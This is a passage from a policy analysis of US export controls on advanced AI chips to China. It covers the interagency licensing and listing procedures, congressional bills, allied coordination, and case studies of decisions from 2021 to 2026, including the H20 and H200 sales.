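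The usual reply is that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever chips Washington sold it. In an essay for Perry World House, Sam Bresnick describes a two-track policy in which Beijing supports its own chipmakers while Chinese companies get what they can from abroad. Officials have told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. Officials reportedly want domestic chips for running models, and have considered allowing H200s only for advanced research. Bresnick argues that strict controls would now add little to this effort, because Beijing already expects to be cut off again.

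Bresnick is probably right about the present. Beijing now puts the same pressure on Chinese buyers that American controls did, so Alibaba's engineers would not go back to using Nvidia chips for everything if the controls were lifted. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* mentions chip incentives of up to $70 billion. Bresnick's reply is weaker for the years before 2023, when Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips almost exclusively despite the government's 2014 plans for self-sufficiency.

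The two kinds of control also have opposite effects on Huawei. Withholding Nvidia's chips brings it customers, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips it can make. Since Huawei already cannot meet demand, extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run, but they give it better feedback and may let it charge higher prices. The substitution argument is therefore much stronger for the quality of Huawei's chips and software in 2030 than for the number of chips it makes now.

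### What the controls cost American companies

In 2024, economists at the New York Fed published the best-known study of what the controls cost American companies. They compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar companies whose customers had not. In the weeks after an announcement, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected from market movements, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Bank lending to these suppliers, their profits and their employment also fell. Many stopped selling even to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost sales with sales in the United States or friendly countries.

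This is unusually good evidence about cause because it compares affected companies with unaffected ones. But it mostly concerns controls on named customers such as Huawei, and it covers many products besides AI chips. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' forecasts, which can be wrong.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when BIS restricted its H20 AI chip, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company's share of the Chinese market has since fallen to zero. The US controls don't explain all of that decline, because the Chinese government kept Nvidia out after the United States had allowed sales again.

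The concern behind these numbers, also raised in the CSIS series, is that lost sales reduce research and so weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. So far this has not happened at Nvidia, whose research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have risen further with Chinese revenue, but McGuire notes that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. When a company can sell every chip it makes, a lost Chinese sale costs it at most a difference in price. The H20s were an exception, since Nvidia had made them for China and few others wanted them. The argument about research is stronger for makers of ordinary chipmaking tools, and would become stronger for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

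### From less compute to a weaker army

Almost none of these studies measures what happens to the PLA when China has fewer chips. McGuire focuses on AI laboratories and cloud companies, the New York Fed's economists on American suppliers, and Zakaria on China's total computing power.

A national shortage of computing power need not affect the military. Suppose the PLA and its laboratories use 1 per cent of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 28,000. (The percentage is invented, but the public orders that researchers have found are smaller than this.) If controls halved the national total, Beijing could keep the PLA's compute unchanged by raising its share to 2 per cent, and civilians would bear the whole loss. The state has already rationed chip production in this way, according to a report cited in Moolenaar's letter, which says the government reserved scarce capacity at SMIC for Huawei's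 orders.

Export controls are more likely to affect the PLA through the models it takes from civilian developers. If controls hold DeepSeek back by six months, PLA units get each improvement six months late. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". The value of that time depends on how much worse PLA units perform with the older model.

Researchers could measure how much a delay in access to better models would hurt the PLA by comparing different releases of a Chinese model on the same task. They could give several groups of officers the same planning exercise, or have several teams attack the same defended network, with each group or team using a different release. If a model released six months earlier did nearly as well as the newer one, a delay of that length would hurt the PLA little in that task. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models,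 so an American war college could run the planning exercise without secret intelligence.

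## How an assessment reaches the people who write and apply the rules

If an American war college ran that exercise and found that officers using the older model planned noticeably worse, no law would automatically block chip sales as a result. A government official would have to raise the finding in one of several procedures, which cover a single sale, a single buyer or a whole class of chips. The Pentagon takes part in nearly all of these procedures but controls only one.

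### A licence application, day by day

An exporter who wants to sell, say, 5,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company applies to BIS. Within nine days BIS has to approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, send it back, or refer it to other departments. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations on licence procedure, the departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types. (The regulation also still names the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.)

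The reviewing departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS assumes it has no objection. To stop a sale, the Pentagon therefore has to connect its concern about the PLA's interest in AI to the specific buyer, chips and rule, because reporting that interest isn't enough. A presumption of denial largely spares the Pentagon from having to make this argument, but since January 2026 BIS has reviewed H200s case by case, so the Pentagon has to make it for each sale.

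If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which a Commerce civil servant chairs. A department that objects to the committee's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees sit. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs, and finally to the president.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
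|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to the 90 days the government has to settle an application or send it to the president. But a licence can take much longer, because the count pauses while the exporter answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while American officials check the buyer's identity and reliability. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account too.

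Few applications reach the Operating Committee, and fewer go on to the Advisory Committee. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, said in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 per cent of applications traditionally reached it and that departments appealed 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions. Out of 10,000 applications, about 100 would therefore reach the Operating Committee and 5 to 10 the Advisory Committee. Kim added that new rules on Huawei, SMIC and military end users had greatly increased the Operating Committee's work by 2021.

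### Where the other departments can outvote the Pentagon

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon agency, reviews export applications for the Defense Department. It gathers the views of the armed services and the department's technical specialists and sends BIS a single recommendation. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the department mainly considers whether and how an export could improve the recipient's armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies can send nonvoting representatives to the committees.

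The chair of the Operating Committee usually makes its decisions alone, after hearing from the four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State). Some subjects go to a majority vote, including commercial communications satellites and anything the government has formally classed as an emerging or foundational technology. BIS wrote the chip rules under its ordinary powers, so the chair presumably decides disputes about AI chips without a vote.

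The four departments vote at the Advisory Committee, and a tie leaves the chair's decision in place. Suppose the chair approves the 5,000 H200s and the Pentagon appeals. To overturn the approval, it needs two of the other three departments to vote with it. If only Energy does, the vote is 2–2 and the sale goes ahead. The same tie would have blocked the sale if the chair had refused it, so a lot depends on one civil servant's initial decision. The appeal to the Advisory Committee must also come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post, and the defense secretary must personally make any later appeals, something a cabinet secretary won't do often for one shipment.

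Members of Congress have accused Commerce of routinely ignoring the Pentagon. Kim replies that the vast majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair overruled the Pentagon only when the facts or the regulations didn't support a denial. Kim made those decisions and so isn't a neutral judge of them. The unanimity is a little puzzling, because applications reach the committee only when departments disagree. Presumably the departments came to agree during the discussion, perhaps after one of them added conditions or gave in, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

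BIS can also remove licence conditions after the departments have agreed on them. Departments tend to add conditions when certain technologies are going to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). In June 2025 GAO reported that BIS had removed conditions it considered redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms, and recommended that BIS consult the other departments before removing any. That seems right even if most of the removals were harmless, since the Pentagon may have accepted a sale only because of a condition.

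### Adding a company to the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign organisations go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury also vote. Any member can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add an organisation and a unanimous vote to remove one.

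Under its regulations, BIS can list an organisation only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. A procurement record that names a missile laboratory, its supplier and the chip is a specific fact, even if nobody can prove that the chip arrived. A general finding that the PLA wants advanced chips would not be enough to list any particular company.

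The voting rules give the Pentagon more power here than in licensing. Although it still can't add a company alone, it can hold up a removal without another department's support. A department that wants the company off the list can appeal to the Advisory Committee, which decides by majority, so the Pentagon's power falls short of a veto. Even so, a wrongly listed company will find it hard to get off the list, because it has to persuade every department or hope that one of them will appeal on its behalf, and it can't use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure against the decision.

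### The Pentagon's own list

The Pentagon can put companies on the 1260H list without a vote by other departments. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the defense secretary to identify Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, report them to the armed services committees every year, and publish the unclassified names. The secretary may consult other departments but doesn't have to.

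A company can be listed because the PLA owns or controls it, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Congress defined contributors broadly enough to include companies that receive certain kinds of state help or have a site in an official military-civil fusion zone. A listing therefore doesn't by itself show that a company has sold anything to the PLA.

The consequences Congress attached to the Pentagon's list mostly concern the Pentagon's own purchases. Congress did not require Commerce to act on a listing, and the Entity List rests on a different law with a different test. For example, when the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, the company was not on the Entity List. SMIC is on both lists, but it went on the Entity List first, in 2020, and on the Pentagon's list in 2021, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data.

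Keeping the lists separate makes some sense, because whether the Pentagon should buy from a company is a different question from whether selling it chips would strengthen the PLA. The separation also matters less than it seems for the most advanced chips, because every buyer in China needs a licence for them anyway. A licensing officer can still treat a 1260H listing as a reason to examine the buyer more closely.

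### Making a new control

Of all the procedures, section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest to requiring a proper threat assessment. According to the text on FindLaw, the president leads a process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must draw on public sources, intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and advice from committees of outside experts. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The public gets a chance to comment.

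Commerce then sets the control, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. When it reviews licence applications for these technologies, it must consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat from each proposed export. The State Department proposes the same control to the relevant international regime, and if the regime hasn't adopted it after three years, officials may consider whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

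These questions are sensible, and two are close to ones Goodman and colleagues asked about computers in 1995. But the procedure has been slow. The Act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out, so BIS had to ask the public what the words might mean.

BIS made the October 2022 chip controls by ordinary rulemaking instead. It drafts a rule, other departments review the draft, and BIS publishes the text in the Federal Register. The 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to seek comments first, so it can issue an "interim final" rule that takes effect before the public responds. This stops Chinese buyers from stockpiling during a comment period, but engineers who could spot a technical mistake may not see the rule until it is about to take effect. BIS took a year to replace the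 ambiguous measure in its first chip rule with TPP.

The ordinary route requires less analysis. The 2018 Act states a policy of using controls only after "full consideration" of their economic impact, and of restricting goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. But it doesn't specify how officials should determine the economic impact or the military contribution, which is partly why Triolo could complain that nobody had weighed the costs of the chip rules.

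BIS can act faster still by sending a letter telling one company that a certain product now needs a licence for a certain destination. The requirement binds that company at once. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed a letter about the A100 and H100, six weeks before the general rule. It also disclosed the April 2025 letter about the H20. Section 1758 allows such letters as interim controls, and the End-User Review Committee can choose one instead of a public listing.

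Letters suit urgent intelligence, because BIS can stop a shipment without telling the buyer why. But a letter to Nvidia does not restrict a competitor with a similar chip, so BIS has to write to the competitor too. The public may not hear of a letter unless the company that received it discloses it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours strict controls, describes a bill by Representative Michael McCaul that would send these letters through interagency review, which suggests that BIS can now send at least some of them without asking the Pentagon.

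### The White House

Arguments about a whole policy usually go to the National Security Council (NSC), whose staff work for the president and bring the departments together. The staff have no vote on licences, but they can consider an intelligence estimate alongside the State Department's view of the allies and Commerce's view of the cost before BIS drafts anything. Jake Sullivan ran this process when BIS wrote the first chip controls.

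The president can also decide first and leave the departments to write the rule. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. BIS changed its licensing policy about five weeks later. An assessment that reaches BIS after such an announcement can still affect the conditions of sale, but probably not whether the sales happen.

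Outside researchers have no formal role in these decisions, but they comment on rules, testify, brief officials and sometimes serve on advisory committees. Section 1758 requires at least half the members of the main committee on emerging technology to have security clearances sufficient for classified advice. A study of PLA tenders usually influences a licence only if someone at DTSA or BIS happens to read it, or if a member of Congress cites it at a hearing.

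### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress can question officials, fund BIS and rewrite the law. It often puts export controls into the annual defence bill because that bill nearly always passes. Early versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act show two quite different ways Congress could be involved in chip licences.

In December 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement, Representative Brian Mast introduced *H.R. 6875* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which he modelled on the law that lets Congress review arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block them by joint resolution. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), the bill also requires "verifiable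 safeguards" that the chips will not improve the buyer country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Before any sale, officials would have to produce a strategy that assesses those capabilities and China's own chip production.

Congress's power to block a sale is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead. The duty to notify might matter more, since officials would have to explain a sale before it went ahead. The safeguards would be the hardest to carry out, because officials still have no reliable way to check how a buyer uses its chips.

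Senator Jim Banks's version would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to his *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that a sale will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing end-user controls or give unauthorised parties remote access. Only the last two conditions have much to do with the PLA. Commerce could make most of this certification using order books and factory schedules, whereas Mast's bill would require a judgement of military capability.

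The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill in January 2026 (w.media, *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). In June Mast proposed adding chip licensing to the House defence bill as a new section 1758A of the 2018 Act (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Banks announced on 14 July that his version was in the Senate's defence bill, but a motion to advance that bill failed the same day by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On 3 December Tim Scott became the last committee chairman to accept the chip measures (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

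The final text of the defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, came out on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make businesses track their chips. Chris McGuire told the reporters that the bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the text, so these measures were not yet law.

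Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company in several smuggling investigations. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. Members already had years of reports on Chinese military AI, but this scandal, rather than a new estimate of the PLA's computing needs, led them to support the bill that month.

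### The Netherlands and Japan

American controls on chipmaking machines work much better if other suppliers join in. Governments usually coordinate controls on arms and goods with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it was never likely to agree on measures against China. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that such difficulties have led some officials and experts to favour smaller groups of like-minded states.

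In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers, whose foreign competitors could still sell to China. After talks, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add controls, though the three governments did not publish the agreement. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July. In September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin layer of water. (The Dutch government had already kept ASML's very best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019.)

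Neither country's rule was formally aimed at China. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid unwanted dependence on others and preserve the country's technological lead. The Netherlands could therefore adopt a similar control for its own reasons, one of them commercial, without accepting the whole American assessment of the PLA. Dutch military intelligence publicly warned about Chinese spying in April 2024, seven months after the controls took effect. That warning can't have prompted them, although the service may well have said the same in private earlier.

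Allies who agree to restrict a machine may still disagree about spare parts and repairs, which keep the machines already in China running. The MATCH Act, a bill by Representative Michael Baumgartner that is also in the December defence text, is meant to close such gaps. A June version on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) sought allied controls with a presumption of denial for China's most important chip factories, and licence requirements for servicing their machines. McGuire says the December version is softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. This threat may get quicker results than sharing intelligence with The Hague or Tokyo, but it also gives ASML and its Japanese competitors a good reason to remove American parts from their machines.

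### Closed doors and few courts

A company that applies for a licence learns the decision but not what each department argued or what evidence it used. Kim, who otherwise defends the system, concedes that this makes it harder for companies to judge which sales to pursue. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must explain why, but only as far as national security allows. The company then has 20 days to reply. If its application goes to the Operating Committee, it can argue its case there in person.

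Officials answer that if they told a Chinese buyer why they suspected it, the buyer would know what to hide. That is a good reason to keep sources secret, but not to withhold the reasoning in every case. Kim suggests that Commerce publish more advisory opinions and answers to common questions, which would show exporters what the rules allow without exposing an informant.

Companies have little recourse in court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law American companies normally use to ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary or unsupported decision. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but those cases are much harder to win.

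The Pentagon's list has no such exemption, so it gives some idea of what judges would do. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the law. The Pentagon had relied largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, and the judge did not think these made Xiaomi a military company. The Pentagon soon dropped the listing. Later challenges have been harder to win, and in July 2025 another judge upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

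Courts review the 1260H list much more closely than the Entity List, even though only the Entity List can stop a company from buying chips. Defenders of the exemption say that judges are badly placed to weigh intelligence, and that a lawsuit could hold up a control while the chips were being shipped. Delay is a serious worry because nobody can recall a chip from a Chinese data centre, but a court could let the control stand while it heard the case. As for weighing intelligence, the judge in the Xiaomi case could see that the evidence was thin without making foreign policy.

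### Commerce as promoter and regulator

The Commerce Department promotes American exports, and one of its bureaus also decides which exports to prohibit. The department chairs the Operating Committee, the Advisory Committee, the Review Board and the End-User Review Committee. Critics conclude from these roles that the military view starts at a disadvantage.

Kim replies that Commerce votes to refuse a licence whenever an export would clearly harm American forces, whatever the sale is worth. In less direct cases, Commerce can point out something the Pentagon may miss, which is that if the buyer can easily get the same product from a foreign company, the American exporter loses the sale and the buyer still gets the product. Both points are fair, but Kim also says that departments define national security differently when the military link is not obvious. The chairmanships matter most in those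 cases, which include sales of AI chips to civilian cloud companies.

In 2021 the House considered an amendment that, in Kim's account, would have let any one agency's view dominate the process. The amendment failed. A Pentagon veto would have replaced one bias with another, because the Pentagon doesn't bear the cost of lost sales and would seldom be blamed for blocking a sale. A smaller change would be to choose the Operating Committee's chair from outside Commerce.

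Trade negotiations are a bigger problem than who holds the chair. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that BIS suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade talks with China. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that bargaining with controls puts their credibility at risk. Moving BIS to another department wouldn't have prevented the suspension, because the president runs the trade talks.

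A president may reasonably give up an export control to get something the armed forces need more, such as magnets for missiles. But the Dutch and Japanese governments asked their companies to accept lost sales for security, and those governments will be harder to persuade next time if Washington treats its own controls as something to trade.

### Too few people

BIS's workload has grown along with its budget and staff. According to GAO, its funding roughly doubled between the financial years 2013 and 2024, and its funded posts rose by 45 per cent, from 403 to 585. Over the same years, BIS took over many firearms exports from the State Department and had to administer large new controls on Russia and China. Its staff cover goods ranging from rifle sights to toxins, so only some of them can know much about chips.

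BIS doesn't work alone, as its defenders usually point out. DTSA has its own engineers, and the Energy Department can consult its weapons laboratories. This helps with licence applications, which the other departments have 30 days to review, but it helps less with checking what happened to chips after a sale or finding out whether a control worked.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, BIS told Congress that its controls had helped national security "by ensuring that sensitive dual-use items" and other goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is even half right, the controls did not ensure this, and Congress would learn more from an estimate of how many controlled chips had got through.

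## What rules and licence decisions from 2021 to 2026 show

The Pentagon can have several formal chances to object to a chip sale and still fail to stop it. Six decisions between 2021 and 2026 allow a rough test of how much military assessments affect policy. If officials acted soon after learning something new about the PLA, an assessment may well have prompted them. If policy changed but the evidence didn't, the cause was probably something else. Secret evidence can make this test misleading, but using it is better than relying on the reasons officials give in public.

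### Phytium and the supercomputing centres, April 2021

On 8 April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Three of them, including Phytium, design processors, and the other four are the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later said they had been listed for supporting China's military actors, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" and/or its weapons of mass destruction. Because the "and/or" applies to all seven as a group, readers cannot tell which of them, if any, had helped with nuclear weapons.

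The public case against Phytium was much more specific. The day before the listing, The Washington Post reported that Phytium's processors ran a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA institute that simulates hypersonic missiles. The institute had been on the Entity List since 1999. Phytium had designed the processors with American software, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan. These facts connect a named company to a named laboratory and a type of weapon, the kind of link an Entity List decision requires. Several departments must vote on a listing, so officials had almost certainly begun work on this one before the article appeared.

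Commerce had little reason not to list the seven organisations, since restricting them costs American companies far less than restricting a country. But it did not subject Phytium to the strict rule on foreign-made products that it had used against Huawei since 2020, so chips that TSMC made for Phytium in Taiwan could still escape the control, although TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium. Eighteen months later, BIS tightened the restrictions on foreign-made products for 28 organisations that it had listed between 2015 and 2021, including these seven. Commerce seems to have relied on an assessment to decide whom to list in 2021, but not to decide how strict the listing would be.

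### The preamble of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for its first country-wide chip controls in the rule's preamble. It wrote that China was already using advanced computing for military decision-making, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also cited human rights, because the Chinese state uses AI to monitor its citizens.

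These claims are about what China was doing, so they are stronger than claims about what it wanted. BIS publicly supported only some of them. It supported the nuclear weapons claim by pointing to four organisations it had listed in 2015 over supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It also cited five it had listed in 2019 for work on very fast supercomputers and ties to the military, and the seven it had listed in 2021. It cited nothing for the claims about decision-making and electronic warfare, although it may have had secret evidence.

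The preamble also quotes the April 2021 Annual Threat Assessment, in which the intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The quoted passages are about warheads and missiles, with no mention of chips. A country can double its stockpile by building more copies of an existing design, so this forecast is weak evidence that China needed faster computers.

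BIS cited military-civil fusion to justify extending controls from the PLA to every buyer in China. Earlier controls on Americans' activities generally applied only if they knew about a forbidden use, and BIS argued that fusion made such uses harder to recognise. It therefore required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if the Americans could not find out what the chips were for.

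BIS apparently set the rule's technical limits at or just below the specifications of a leading product, Nvidia's A100, rather than by estimating what military tasks need. The rule covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800 and connections of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 scored 4,992 and had connections of exactly 600. Goodman and colleagues, by contrast, had started from the least powerful computer that each military task required.

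A separate limit on supercomputers fits the claims about weapons better, because weapons simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic. It applied to machines that could perform at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's figures, about 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

Commerce also made allowances for trade. It issued a temporary licence so that factories in China could keep making certain items for use elsewhere, and it promised case-by-case review for chipmaking tools going to plants in China owned by American or allied companies. Commerce considered the rule urgent, so it did not use the section 1758 procedure, which would have let the public comment first. The threat assessment it quoted was already 18 months old, so the urgency must have had another source, perhaps secret reports or a fear that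 Chinese buyers would stockpile chips.

The military assessment was one reason for the October 2022 rule, but it probably didn't determine the rule's scope by itself. An official who only wanted to slow down China's weapons laboratories could have stopped at the limit on supercomputers. Denying AI chips to every Chinese company fits better with the aim Jake Sullivan described in a speech three weeks before the rule, which was to have the largest possible lead.

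### The H20, restricted in April 2025 and released in July

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors in a filing and gave the government's reason as the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips, neither of which TPP measures.

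The H20 is poorly suited to nuclear simulation, the use that the word "supercomputer" suggests. It performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a twentieth of what the older A100 can do, so a weapons laboratory would need about 100,000 H20s to reach 100 petaflops. But about 4,500 H20s would exceed the limit for 32-bit arithmetic, so a large AI cluster can count as a supercomputer under the rules. The government was presumably worried about AI, but it did not publicly name any PLA unit or weapon that would use the chips.

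In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all, and officials cited reasons unrelated to how the PLA might use an H20. Lutnick hoped that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology, and also connected the sales to a deal over rare earth magnets. Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

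Twenty former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote to Lutnick on 28 July to oppose the sales. They argued that the H20 runs trained models better than the H100, that China's armed forces would benefit, and that making chips for China would worsen shortages at home. They were right about the H20's performance, because its memory is faster. Their claim that China's armed forces would benefit was a forecast, and like the government in April, they did not identify a military user.

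Supporters of the sales replied that Huawei could already offer comparable chips, so a ban mostly helped Huawei. That argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why the policy changed between April and July. Huawei did not catch up in that time, and the administration published no evidence that the risk had fallen. Bessent's remark about negotiations better explains the reversal, in which a trade deal outweighed the military concern.

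### The H200 and the 25 per cent

Pottinger repeated the warning about the H200 at a House hearing in January 2026, saying that selling it would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). The administration argued that the chips on sale to China are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Both can be true, since a chip can be well behind America's best and still much better than anything the PLA can get from Huawei.

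In the rule that allowed the sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote far less about China's armed forces than it had in its 2022 rule. BIS justified the change on the grounds that American leadership in AI benefits national security. It did not withdraw its earlier claims about nuclear design and electronic warfare or explain why they now mattered less.

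BIS again seems to have fitted its limits to existing products. The case-by-case policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's figures, just under the limit.

Some of the conditions concern the PLA. An exporter must certify that existing rules on military users don't prohibit the sale, and that the buyer will screen its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An American laboratory must test chips from every shipment before they leave, but the tests measure the chips' speed and don't show where they will go.

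The government also had a financial reason to approve more sales, because under the arrangement it would receive up to 25 per cent of the revenue (Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*). Forkast cites Reuters data that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each. A quarter of that would be about $13.5 billion, though this total was never realistic because Nvidia had only about 700,000 of the chips in stock.

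### 3.4 million requested, 879,868 approved

Licence decisions are normally secret. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications for H200-class chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

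About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that are now on the Pentagon's 1260H list. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*, gives the dates on which they joined it:

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the 1260H list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
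| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | |

The records described the AI chips for China as "approved, not shipped" (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). When BIS granted the licences, only Tencent was on the list, with 17 per cent of the chips. Chris McGuire therefore overstated the finding when he called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies on the list (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)).

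McGuire's underlying criticism is still fair. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had already told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list, so the Pentagon had assessed them before the licences were issued. Tencent had been on the list for about a year. The Pentagon can review chip licences, so either its reviewers accepted the sale to Tencent or the other departments overruled them. The accounts of the released data don't show which happened. A listing does not prove that Tencent supplies the PLA, but officials should be able to explain why it was acceptable to license 150,000 chips for a listed company.

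Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the approval rate of one in four as a sign that BIS was being selective. The rate is weak evidence of that, because companies can ask for more chips than they expect to get, and BIS may still have been considering some of the other 2.56 million in May.

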